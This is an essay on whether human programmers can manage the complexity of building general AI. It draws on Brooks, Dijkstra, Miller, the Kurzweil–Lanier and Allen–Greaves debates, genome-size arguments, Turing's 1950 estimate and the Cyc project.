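# Can human programmers manage the complexity of building general AI?

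## The question, and what software engineers mean by complexity

General artificial intelligence, or general AI, is a system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do, where a narrow system does one of them, such as playing chess. Critics have doubted for many reasons that anyone could build it. One of those doubts concerns the builders. Software already strains the people who write it, and a program with the abilities of a mind would presumably be far more complicated than an airline booking system or a payroll. Perhaps it is too complicated for people to write at all. As an argument in steps:

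1. General AI needs a design of at least a certain complexity.
2. Human teams can handle designs only up to some lower complexity.
3. Tools do not raise that limit enough to close the gap.
4. So people cannot build general AI.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The three main replies each target a different premise. Some engineers reject premise 3. They point out that design tools improve, and that a good tool makes the next one quicker or cheaper to build, so the gains compound and the limit rises. Machine learning researchers dispute premise 1, or at least the usual reading of it. They argue that the finished system may be enormously complex while the part that people write stays short, because a training process sets the rest from data. Others would raise the limit in premise 2 directly by increasing what a human brain can take in or hold, for instance with implants.

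Building a system is also different from understanding it or vouching for it. Building means making a system that works, understanding means being able to explain how its parts produce its behaviour, and vouching means having good grounds for trusting that behaviour in cases nobody has tried. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, so building does not always require understanding. The four steps above are about building, but some of the evidence cited about them concerns understanding. An example is the "complexity brake", the claim by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves that a natural system gets harder to understand the more people learn about it.

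Even ordinary programs are hard to vouch for. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He wanted programmers to construct a proof of correctness alongside the program. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, a paper on why programming stays hard, doubted that proofs would be enough. They took so much work that programmers had completed them for only a few substantial programs, and even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

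### The software crisis

Programmers were worrying about the limits of their craft in the 1960s. In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee sponsored a conference at Garmisch, Germany, where more than fifty people from eleven countries discussed unreliable programs and large projects that missed their schedules and specifications. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the report of the meeting, explains that the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative. It implied that software needed the kind of theory and discipline that older branches of engineering already had.

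Many histories date the "software crisis" from the Garmisch conference. The historian Thomas Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, thinks the phrase caught on mainly after Dijkstra's lecture four years later. He also found that 28 of the 53 full participants at Garmisch had contributed to Algol, a programming language, or to work based on it, and that nobody who managed ordinary corporate programming attended. The conference is therefore decent evidence of what the people who wrote compilers and operating systems found hard, but weaker evidence about software in general.

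Dijkstra attributed the crisis to computers becoming more than a thousand times as powerful and society's ambitions for them growing in proportion. He expected better tools to raise ambitions too. Once free of clumsy languages, programmers would take on problems that had been out of reach, and programming would stay very difficult. This matters for premise 2 because if programmers always work close to their limit, they will always struggle, and we can't tell from their struggles whether the limit is moving.

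He was nonetheless optimistic about the short run. He thought that before the end of the 1970s, programmers could be building the kinds of systems that then strained their abilities, almost without bugs and with a few percent of the labour. But in 1986 Brooks was still describing missed schedules, blown budgets and flawed products.

### What one person can hold in mind

Dijkstra said that a competent programmer is aware of "the strictly limited size of his own skull". Psychologists have measured one such limit, the number of items a person can hold and manipulate in working memory at once. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected experiments in which people repeated back a list they had heard, and put the usual span at about seven items.

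Miller concluded that the limit on memory applies to the number of "chunks", his name for familiar units, and depends very little on how much information each chunk contains. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10. If memory held a fixed quantity of information, a person who can repeat seven digits should manage only two or three such words, but people managed about five. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, drilled himself to group binary digits in threes and give each group a new name from 0 to 7. He could remember 12 of these names, which are worth 36 binary digits, and with larger groups he reached about 40. Without this technique, people manage about nine.

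Later work has lowered the number. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treated Miller's seven as a rough estimate and argued for a real limit of three to five chunks, about four on average, when the experiment stops people from regrouping the items. In experiments described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not silently rehearse remembered about three chunks, whatever the chunks' size. Psychologists disagree about whether there is a fixed number of slots. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* sets out a rival account, in which people spread a shared resource over as many items as they like and remember each one less precisely as the number grows.

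For the question of general AI, the exact number matters less than Smith's trick. Programmers have their own version, called abstraction, which hides detail behind a simpler description so that a designer can ignore it. Once a routine for sorting a list works, everyone else on the project can treat it as a single step. If every part of a design consists of four smaller parts, ten levels cover more than a million details (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576), and nobody has to think about more than four things at a time.

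A small working memory limits the complexity of what a person can design only when the design cannot be split into parts that people can safely ignore while working on the rest. Dijkstra said nearly the same. He rejected a supposed law that the effort of writing a program grows with the square of its length, and thought that with suitable abstractions effort need only grow in proportion to length. But he also believed that people can satisfactorily solve only those problems that have "a nicely factored solution". Experiments on memory for lists of digits cannot show whether intelligence has one.

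### What a team adds, and what it costs

Adding people to a job that is too big for one person helps less in software than in picking cotton. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) gives two reasons. New people need training, which takes effort in proportion to their number. They also need to coordinate, and if every part of the job has to fit every other part, the effort this takes grows much faster. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, which is 110 times as many pairs for ten times the people.

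Brooks's worked example is a job that should take three people four months. The first of its four stages takes two months instead of the planned one, so the manager adds two people. One of the three experienced programmers then spends a month training them. This uses up three person-months that the estimate didn't include, and the team has to redivide the job among five people. At the end of that month, the project is as late as if nobody had joined. From this Brooks drew the law now named after him, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," though he said he was "oversimplifying outrageously" in stating it.

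The law is about late projects and does not imply that large teams fail. The pair count also assumes that everyone needs to talk to everyone. If the hundred people are split into ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, the count drops from 4,950 to 495, with 45 pairs in each team and 45 among the leaders. This is abstraction applied to people, and it too fails when changes inside one part keep breaking another, because the leaders cannot carry all the messages.

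Brooks knew this from managing the design of OS/360, IBM's operating system for its System/360 computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it took perhaps 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. He considered whether ten excellent programmers could have built it instead. Even if each were seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and the small team gained another factor of seven from needing less communication, they would have taken about ten years, and the product might have been obsolete by the time they finished.

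OS/360 came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. Yet by 1975 its former manager called it quite reliable and very versatile, which counts somewhat against premise 2. Cases like this are good evidence that cost climbs steeply with size, but they don't show that there is a limit to the size of system programmers can build. To conclude that general AI is beyond such a limit, a critic has to add that it would cost more than anyone would pay or take longer than anyone would wait.

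### Essential and accidental complexity

"No Silver Bullet", Brooks's 1986 paper, gives the standard pessimistic answer to how far tools can reduce the effort of building software. It borrows from Aristotle a distinction between essential and accidental complexity. Essential complexity lies in the problem itself, in working out the data, the rules and how they interlock, and no tool removes it. Accidental complexity comes from the means of writing software, such as awkward languages or a long wait for a turn on the machine, and tools can remove it. Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He expected a tenfold gain from many innovations pursued together.

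He named four properties of software that he thought irreducible:

- **Complexity.** Programmers merge any two similar parts into one, so a bigger program has more *different* parts, where a bigger building mostly repeats the same ones. The parts also interact, and the complexity of the whole grows faster than its size.
- **Conformity.** Software has to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times, often for no deep reason. No redesign of the software alone can simplify that away.
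- **Changeability.** Users push a successful program beyond its original purpose, and it usually outlives the hardware it first ran on.
- **Invisibility.** A program has no shape in space. An architect can draw a floor plan, but a programmer who tries to draw a program ends up with several different diagrams on top of one another.

It is unclear how much of this applies to general AI. Brooks noted that physicists expect to find simple principles beneath the complexity they study, while software engineers cannot, because much of the complexity they face is arbitrary. Intelligence could be like either case. If a few principles generate most of it, the essential design might be small. If it is closer to a payroll system, with thousands of special rules that exist for historical reasons, the design is large and cannot be made much shorter. Brooks also disagreed, in effect, with Dijkstra's hopes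 for abstraction. He wrote that a description of a program that leaves out its complexity often leaves out its essence, whereas physics progressed by leaving out complications that were not essential to what it modeled.

### The bound, and what it leaves open

The pessimism about tools rests on simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of all effort that goes into accidental work, with the rest going into essential work. A perfect tool eliminates the accidental work, so the job takes 1 − *a* of its original time. Tools can therefore speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*). If half of all effort is accidental, the best possible tool doubles the speed. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths.

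Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. These languages let programmers write in terms closer to the problem and leave the translation to a compiler. By the same formula, a fivefold gain requires *a* to be at least four fifths, so most of a programmer's effort before those languages must have gone into accidents. Brooks believed that by 1986 the conceptual part took most of the time. His whole forecast rests on that estimate, which he did not support with measurements.

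If he was right, the gains from tools of this kind can't keep compounding. The bound applies to all of them combined, because once the accidental work is gone, the next tool has nothing left to remove.

But the formula assumes that people do the essential part. Brooks considered whether the techniques of his day could automate some of it. He thought expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists, could give novice programmers good advice. Programs that wrote other programs from a statement of the problem worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few numbers describe the problem and the methods of solution are already known. He found it hard to imagine how anyone would extend them to ordinary software. He also recommended that teams "grow" software, with the brain as his model, but he meant that programmers should start from a bare running program and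 write one addition after another, not that the software should learn from data.

These were reasonable verdicts on the technology of 1986, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. Let *h* be the share of the original work that people still have to do, whether essential or accidental. Ignoring the machine's running time, the limit becomes 1/*h*. Suppose essential work is half of the total, and a machine takes over all the accidental work and half of the essential work. People then keep a quarter of the total, and the limit is fourfold. If they keep a fiftieth, it is fiftyfold. The share *h* includes the time people spend checking what the machine produced and deciding exactly what to build. Brooks considered deciding what to build the hardest single part of the job, and thought no client could finish it before trying out some working versions.

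## Lanier and Allen against Kurzweil on whether software can keep up

The best-known case for expecting programmers to reach general AI comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who predicts that machines will overtake human intelligence in the first half of this century. Critics challenged this prediction in two exchanges, both mainly about whether software would improve fast enough to make use of faster machines. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, began the first with *One Half a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge in September 2000. Kurzweil answered there in 2001 with *One Half an Argument*. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves began the second in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011.

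### Brittleness and legacy code

Lanier complained that software hadn't benefited from Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. As processors became faster and memory cheaper, programs became so much slower and more bloated that they used up the gain. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved, but he thought the core techniques for writing software hadn't kept up with hardware. He also thought that people who expected machines to take over in about 2020 were confusing the ideal computers of theory with real ones. Lanier wrote that real computers break for reasons people can't always analyse, and seem to resist many attempts to improve them.

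Lanier called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends," tending to fail outright when conditions differ slightly from those its programmers had in mind. Brittleness makes old code expensive, because once other programs depend on a piece of code, nobody dares to change it much. The larger a system gets, the more of it is likely to be this "legacy" code. Programmers then spend their time on small incompatibilities between pieces that different people wrote in different contexts. They could plan ahead to spare their successors the trouble, but planning is slow and costly, and faster processors push companies to release new versions sooner. So each programmer takes shortcuts that cause problems for the next one. Lanier thought that some of these failings might arise even if non-human agents were writing the code.

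Lanier was in one way more pessimistic than Brooks, who thought the gains from better tools would run out. If Lanier is right, the difficulties also compound, because each generation of software inherits the shortcuts of the one before, and better tools help people write more software. That would support premise 3, that tools don't sufficiently raise the limit on what teams can handle. But his evidence was his experience as a programmer, and he didn't measure how fast the difficulties grow.

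Kurzweil replied that complex software isn't always brittle. He pointed to programs that land aircraft and programs that monitor patients in intensive care, which rarely break down, and said he knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused. These examples are good evidence that complex software can be reliable, but Lanier's claim was that it can't be "reliable but modifiable". Engineers seldom change landing software, and retesting it when they do is very expensive. A general AI would presumably need many revisions before it worked at all, so the important question here is whether complex software can stay reliable when it is modified, and Kurzweil's examples don't settle that.

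Kurzweil's second reply has aged better. It drew on his work in pattern recognition, where engineers use what he called self-organising methods. These include neural networks, whose connection strengths are adjusted by training; Markov models, which capture how likely one event is to follow another; and genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a solution and keep the best. Such methods can produce complex behaviour that their designer couldn't have predicted. Kurzweil thought they could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicit logical rules, though he didn't consider them an easy short cut.

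Machine learning researchers give this reply to premise 1, and large language models have since become its main test. The approach also has a drawback that Kurzweil did not dwell on. Designers who can't predict what a system will do have less reason to vouch for it, so self-organising methods may make general AI easier to build but harder to trust.

### Costs that outgrow the problem

Lanier had a separate argument about running time. Around 1990, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index his files for searching by content. Ten years later, indexing took all night on a far faster laptop.

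Part of his explanation was that, with many algorithms, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the time needed to solve it. Suppose hardware speed doubles ten times, making it 1,024 times faster. If the running time is proportional to the size of the problem *n*, the new machine can solve a problem 1,024 times as large in the same time. If the time grows with *n*², it can solve one only 32 times as large. If the time grows with 2ⁿ, it can add only ten items to the old problem.

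Yet this can't be what slowed down his laptop. Building an index is mostly sorting, and good sorting methods take time proportional to *n* log *n*, which is only slightly worse than linear. Suppose the files grew from a million items to a billion and the processor became a thousand times faster. The running time would grow by a factor of log(10⁹)/log(10⁶), or 1.5, so a one-hour job would take an hour and a half. Lanier's second explanation accounts for more of the slowdown. Hard disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the interfaces that read the disks. If a disk holds 800 times as much and the interface is 100 times as fast, reading the whole disk takes eight times as long, so a one-hour job takes all night, whatever the algorithm. This is an ordinary bottleneck, which engineers can fix by speeding up the interface.

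Kurzweil answered the complaint about sluggish machines by saying that users keep asking their software to do more. If they stopped, faster processors would soon remove the delays. He answered the mathematical point with the example of the brain, observing that connections between neurons work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet the brain thinks in real time by doing a great many things at once. So at least one way of producing human intelligence needs no more computation than a brain can do. This is a sound reply to the worry that intelligence might take too long to compute, but it leaves open whether programmers can find that way or any other.

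Ramez Naam, a writer and former Microsoft engineer, later applied the scaling argument to designing a mind rather than running one. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, so there would be no runaway improvement. The figure is √2 divided by 2, which assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can produce a mind of intelligence 1 at most. His own example contradicts this assumption, because in it a team of intelligence 1 has just produced a mind of intelligence 2.

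The example becomes consistent if a designer of intelligence *I* can overcome a difficulty of 4*I*. The team, at 1, can then overcome a difficulty of 4, which is the square of 2, and a designer in general produces a mind of intelligence 2√*I*. The first AI, at 2, produces one at about 2.8, which produces one at about 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. Naam is still right that there is no runaway, but each machine is more intelligent than its designer, and the last ones are nearly four times as intelligent as the people who started the process. This result assumes that difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, which is a guess. If difficulty grows only in proportion to intelligence, each machine is twice as intelligent as its designer and the series never levels off.

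### The six-year doubling

Lanier thought software had stagnated, and Kurzweil thought it was growing exponentially, though more slowly than hardware. Kurzweil estimated that software development productivity doubles about every six years, while the processing power a dollar buys doubles about every year. Over 25 years, these rates would multiply productivity by about 18 (2^(25/6)) and processing power per dollar by about 33 million (2²⁵). So even by Kurzweil's estimates, hardware would outpace software by a factor of nearly two million. He accordingly expected the hardware for human-level AI around 2020 and the software around 2030.

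Kurzweil cited his forty years of developing software as evidence. He said teams of three or four people at his companies were doing in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. The earlier effort comes to at least 144 person-months, but the implied doubling time for productivity depends on how long "a few months" is.

| New team | Person-months | Gain over 144 | Implied doubling time |
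|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people for 3 months | 9 | 16-fold | 6.3 years |
| 4 people for 4 months | 16 | 9-fold | 7.9 years |
| 4 people for 6 months | 24 | 6-fold | 9.7 years |

On a generous reading, the anecdote therefore gives a doubling time of about six years, and the words "or more" could lower it. Both the estimate and the anecdote come from one man's memory of his own career, so this isn't an independent check. He chose which projects to compare, and he may have remembered the ones that went well. The anecdote also can't show that the growth was exponential, because two points fit either a steady doubling or one large jump in the 1980s with little growth since.

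Kurzweil's other figures measure the price and quality of software rather than the productivity of programmers. He wrote that speech recognition software with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, and that a package with 100,000 words, better in every other respect, cost $50 in 2001. The number of words per dollar rose 10,000-fold in sixteen years, doubling every 1.2 years, five times as fast as the rate he claimed for productivity. But the price of a copy can fall without any gain in productivity when more customers share the cost of development, and better recognition may owe a lot to faster processors.

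If programmers' productivity doubles every six years, it grows about 3.2-fold in a decade. This is consistent with Brooks's forecast that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in that time. Brooks and Kurzweil disagreed about whether the growth can continue. By the formula 1/(1 − *a*), tools that remove only accidental work can bring an 18-fold gain only if at least 94% of the original effort was accidental. But Kurzweil's list of improvements included libraries of ready-made code, which also spare their users some essential work that somebody else has already done. Libraries can keep raising productivity after the accidental work is gone, provided that programmers keep needing things that others have already built. It is doubtful that much of general AI was available in libraries in 2001.

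If programming productivity doubled every six years, it would grow by a factor of about 28 from 2001 to 2030. An effort the size of OS/360, which took 5,000 person-years, could then produce in 2030 what would have taken about 140,000 person-years in 2001. That answers the critics only if writing general AI by hand was a job of roughly that size, and nobody knew how large a job it was.

Kurzweil planned to reverse-engineer the brain, copying its methods region by region and combining them with other approaches. His example was Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and used the models to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and he called that conservative. If there are 300 regions, going from twelve to 300 in thirty years requires the number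 modelled to double about every six and a half years. But researchers tend to begin with the regions that are easiest to study. Experimenters can exactly control the signal that reaches the early stages of hearing, but they have no similar control over the signals that reach regions involved in planning or in understanding an argument.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves made the same objection in general form. AI Impacts, a research group that studies predictions about AI, laid out their argument as a series of premises in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or creating an equivalent from scratch. They conclude that human-level AI is unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the "singularity", when machine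 intelligence exceeds all human capabilities, because none of the three is likely to succeed by then.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) first argue from the history of science that insight arrives irregularly, between long stretches of slow laboratory work, and that a new theory sometimes forces researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. They use the term "complexity brake" to explain why knowledge of the brain doesn't accelerate. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces their main example, that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

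A brake of this kind can slow progress without stopping it. Suppose each new level of understanding takes twice as much research as the one before, and the first takes ten years. If the amount of research per year stays constant, the next levels take 20, 40 and 80 years, and the field practically stalls. If research per year doubles every ten years, each level takes ten years, and progress is steady. Understanding accelerates only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty. Kurzweil in effect claims that it does, because scanners and computers improve exponentially, while Allen and Greaves thought it does not. Neither side measured how fast the difficulty grows. AI Impacts similarly concluded that Allen's case had too little support to be evaluated, and that a proper test would need comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI.

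Allen and Greaves thought a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming", so their essay doesn't directly support the conclusion that people cannot build general AI. Their complexity brake also applies much better to studying brains than to engineering. An engineer can choose a design that is easier to understand than the brain, or can train a system and never understand it in detail. Allen and Greaves ruled this out by asserting that nobody could create the software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. They needed an argument for that, since brewers made beer without understanding yeast, and the progress of language models since the essay was published has made the assertion much harder to defend.

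### Copying a brain without understanding it

Within days, the writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people model and simulate systems without understanding them. Allen and Greaves's answer is that a scan shows where the parts are, but a working model also requires knowing what each part does.

The economist Robin Hanson has an argument about how much knowledge that is. He criticised Allen's reasoning at the time, according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*. His Overcoming Bias blog post *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* compares two routes to human-level AI. Both require people to understand something well enough to build a working substitute for it. Ordinary AI research has to find algorithms that can replace nearly everything useful that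 a whole brain does. Brain emulation, which copies a particular brain cell by cell, only has to find substitutes for the cells. A cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends out signals, and a model of it can leave out anything that doesn't affect those signals.

This is another use of abstraction, and it avoids much of the complexity brake. The brake concerns the difficulty of explaining how billions of neurons together produce thought, and someone who copies the neurons and their connections accurately enough does not need that explanation.

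The difficulty is in knowing what counts as "accurately enough". Another participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether an emulation would need the strength of every connection as well as a map of which cells connect. A commenter who said he was doing research based on such maps replied that the strengths matter, and so does the way they change with experience. He also reported that a project at Harvard and MIT could reconstruct the wiring of a piece of mouse brain with better than 95% accuracy, and he expected no prohibitive obstacle in the next 25 years. But a wiring diagram leaves out both the strengths and how they change, so even a perfect one would be only the start of an emulation. Nobody knew then how much detail a model of a neuron could safely omit. Hanson's argument doesn't resolve that question, but it does show that critics of emulation have to argue about cells rather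 than the complexity of the whole brain.

### The genome as a limit on design

Kurzweil published his own answer, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), within a week or so. He began by complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying. His main argument about complexity, which he had been making for a decade, was that a brain's design can't be very large because the genome containing the inherited instructions for building it is small.

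Kurzweil's target was a passage by Allen and Greaves that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. They wrote that evolution has precisely shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. In 2001 Kurzweil put the genome at 800 million bytes, or 23 million without repeated sequences, which he noted was less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 his second figure was 50 million bytes, according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or by his reckoning a million lines of code.

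He also estimated that the brain has 100 trillion connections. That leaves 25 million bytes with one bit for every 500,000 connections, too little for the genome to list them one by one. Kurzweil concluded that the genome specifies processes, which begin with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves as a person encounters the world.

Kurzweil's byte figure looks too low. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* estimates that the best possible compression of a person's DNA, without another human genome to compare it with, leaves about 4.6 billion bits. That is 575 million bytes, more than eleven times what Kurzweil allowed. Much of this may do nothing for the brain, but identifying which parts to discard on those grounds takes biology, not a compression program. Kurzweil's conclusion still holds, because even 4.6 billion bits is only about one bit for every 22,000 connections.

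The genome has room for several hundred brain regions that each work differently, which is also how Kurzweil described the brain. Divided among 300 regions, 25 million bytes comes to about 83,000 bytes each, roughly the length of a long magazine article. The genome's size therefore rules out a brain in which evolution designed every circuit separately, but it doesn't show that the brain is simple in the way Allen and Greaves denied.

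The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked the argument in 2010, in *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He denied that the genome encodes the brain's design. A genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, and the brain emerges as cells interact during development. Scientists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Getting from Kurzweil's million lines of code to a brain would require simulating all of development.

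Both men accepted that nobody can read the brain's design off the genome, and Kurzweil said he had never claimed otherwise. What remained in dispute was whether the genome's size limits the amount of design. Computer scientists measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. The measure depends on the programming language. Moving from one language to another can add up to a fixed amount, which is the length of a program that translates between them. For a genome, the "language" is a living egg cell and the chemistry it runs on. Someone who wants the brain as a computer program therefore needs at most

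genome + description of the cell and its chemistry + experience.

Kurzweil counted only the first term. The second could be large, and a program that produced a brain by simulating chemistry might be far too slow to run. *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed*, a defense of Kurzweil on LessWrong, argued that the genome sets a tight limit on the information in an embryonic brain. Strictly speaking, that is true only if one takes the cell for granted. But all living things share the cell's chemistry, which did not evolve to store facts about thinking, so it would be surprising if it contained most of the design of intelligence.

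The third term may be the largest, but it isn't work for programmers. The same defender expected an AI to need perhaps 25 years of schooling and several hundred Wikipedias' worth of reading. A comment on another LessWrong essay, *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, explains that this fits with a small genome because DNA can build a system that, after years of learning, can contain much more useful information than the DNA.

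So the genome argument seriously weakens premise 1. The part of a general AI that people have to write could be no longer than programs they already write. But a short design can be hard to find. A million lines of code sounds manageable because programmers usually know what the lines have to do. Knowing that one of the 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes specifies a brain hardly helps anyone find it. Evolution took billions of years to produce a brain.

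### Experience in software and belief in a fast takeoff

Lanier and Allen both spoke from experience of the software business, which may generally make people more sceptical. In 2014 Brian Tomasik, who writes about the long-term consequences of AI, plotted how long various participants in the AI debate had worked in commercial software against how strongly they believed in a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. Those with more years of experience tended to believe in it less.

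Tomasik's sample was small and hand-picked. Even a random sample of a dozen people with a correlation of −0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.83 to +0.10, which includes zero. Hand-picking also adds bias, because the candidates are people who have already made their views on takeoff known. Some study AI risk full time, often because they expect a fast takeoff, and have had little reason to work at a software company. Others are engineers who joined the debate because predictions of a fast takeoff annoyed them. Those two groups would produce a negative correlation even if experience had no effect on what most programmers believe.

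A real correlation would also have two possible explanations. People who have shipped software may know how slowly complicated systems improve, or they may be generalising from software such as payroll systems to a technology that behaves differently. In any case, the participants in these exchanges disagreed despite their experience. Kurzweil had been developing software for forty years when he answered Lanier.

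## Writing intelligence by hand: Turing's estimate and Cyc

Kurzweil's figures for programming productivity did not include how much work it would take to write a general AI by hand. The British mathematician Alan Turing had estimated this in 1950. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project in which his team spent decades writing down common sense one statement at a time. This came fairly close to testing Turing's estimate.

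### Sixty workers for fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the "imitation game", in which a machine does well if an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with it can't reliably tell it from a person. He expected engineers to manage the hardware and thought the main problem was programming. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought most of the storage probably held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ binary digits, at least against a blind man. By his count, the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held twice that.

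Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so 10⁹ digits would take a million days. Sixty people working every day would finish in about 46 years. He estimated fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That is 3,000 person-years for sixty people, or about 4,000 if the million days are spread over years of 250 working days.

OS/360 took more work than Turing's estimate for writing intelligence by hand, so human teams can do jobs of this size. But Turing left out most of what made OS/360 hard. He allowed no time for mistakes or for coordinating sixty people over fifty years, and he assumed that each of them would know what to write.

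Turing proposed instead to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the program short. Teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He didn't expect the first child machine to be any good, so the experimenter would see how well it learned, change it and try again. This resembles evolution, but Turing hoped it would be faster, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

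Rewards and punishments could do part of the teaching, but Turing saw that each one conveys at most one binary digit of information. At one signal a second, the machine would need 32 years without a break to learn 10⁹ binary digits this way. It would therefore also need a language in which the teacher could tell it things.

In 1950, Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He therefore saw that people might build a mind without understanding how it works.

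Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, assessed both routes after half a century of AI research. He thought a billion digits was probably too few but that, with modern programming tools, Turing's estimate of the labour was not too far-fetched. Raising a child machine would take a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the labour of writing an adult mind directly. Hall also noted that adults can still learn, so a program for an adult mind would have to include the ability to learn. Programmers who can write that might as well write it first and let the machine learn the rest.

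Hall's 1% covers only the upbringing. An experimenter might have to raise many machines before one turned out well, and 150 full-time upbringings of twenty years each would use up Turing's 3,000 person-years. The child program may also be short but very hard to find. Hall accepted that it seemed to need "a level of cleverness that has eluded us". Programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area their designers had fixed in advance, and the more general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Many researchers had concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit, and they called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall disagreed, mainly because the scientific community as a whole seems to learn without limit, and a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate how that community works.

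### Why Lenat wanted to write down common sense

Lenat's programs were the most often cited examples of the bootstrap fallacy. In the 1970s he wrote AM, which searched for interesting mathematical ideas using about 250 rules of thumb he supplied. It reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers and then stopped making progress. His next program, Eurisko, could also search for new rules of thumb, but it stopped making progress too.

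Lenat decided that such programs had too little knowledge about the world. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that people learn new things mostly by relating them to what they already know, so a machine with almost no knowledge can hardly learn. They also blamed this lack of knowledge for brittleness, in much the sense Lanier later used the word. People fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, but the expert systems of the day had no general knowledge.

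The name Cyc comes from "encyclopedia", and the team began by encoding encyclopedia articles. They mostly wanted the knowledge that the articles left out because every reader has it. One of their examples was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To infer this, a machine has to be told that people react only to events they know about, that only living people can know about events, that news of famous people spreads widely, and that a famous person's enemies are especially likely to hear it.

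Lenat expected people to write only part of Cyc's knowledge. In his progress report *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explained that a million handwritten statements were supposed to "prime the pump". From the mid-1990s, the system would then help to collect more knowledge by reading and by machine learning. Cyc was therefore a kind of child machine that started with much of its knowledge already written in. Turing had described a version of the child machine with a complete system of logic built in, whose store would hold mostly definitions and propositions.

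### How Cyc works

Cyc stores each piece of knowledge as an assertion in a formal language called CycL. In logical notation, "people love their children" becomes:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, whenever a person x is a parent of y, x loves y. An inference engine, which is a program that derives conclusions from assertions, combines this with other assertions. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an example. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The argument goes roughly like this:

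1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she walked.
3. She had never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

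The engine finds this argument by assuming that the person is *not* smiling and combining assertions until it reaches a contradiction. It records the steps and can give them as an explanation.

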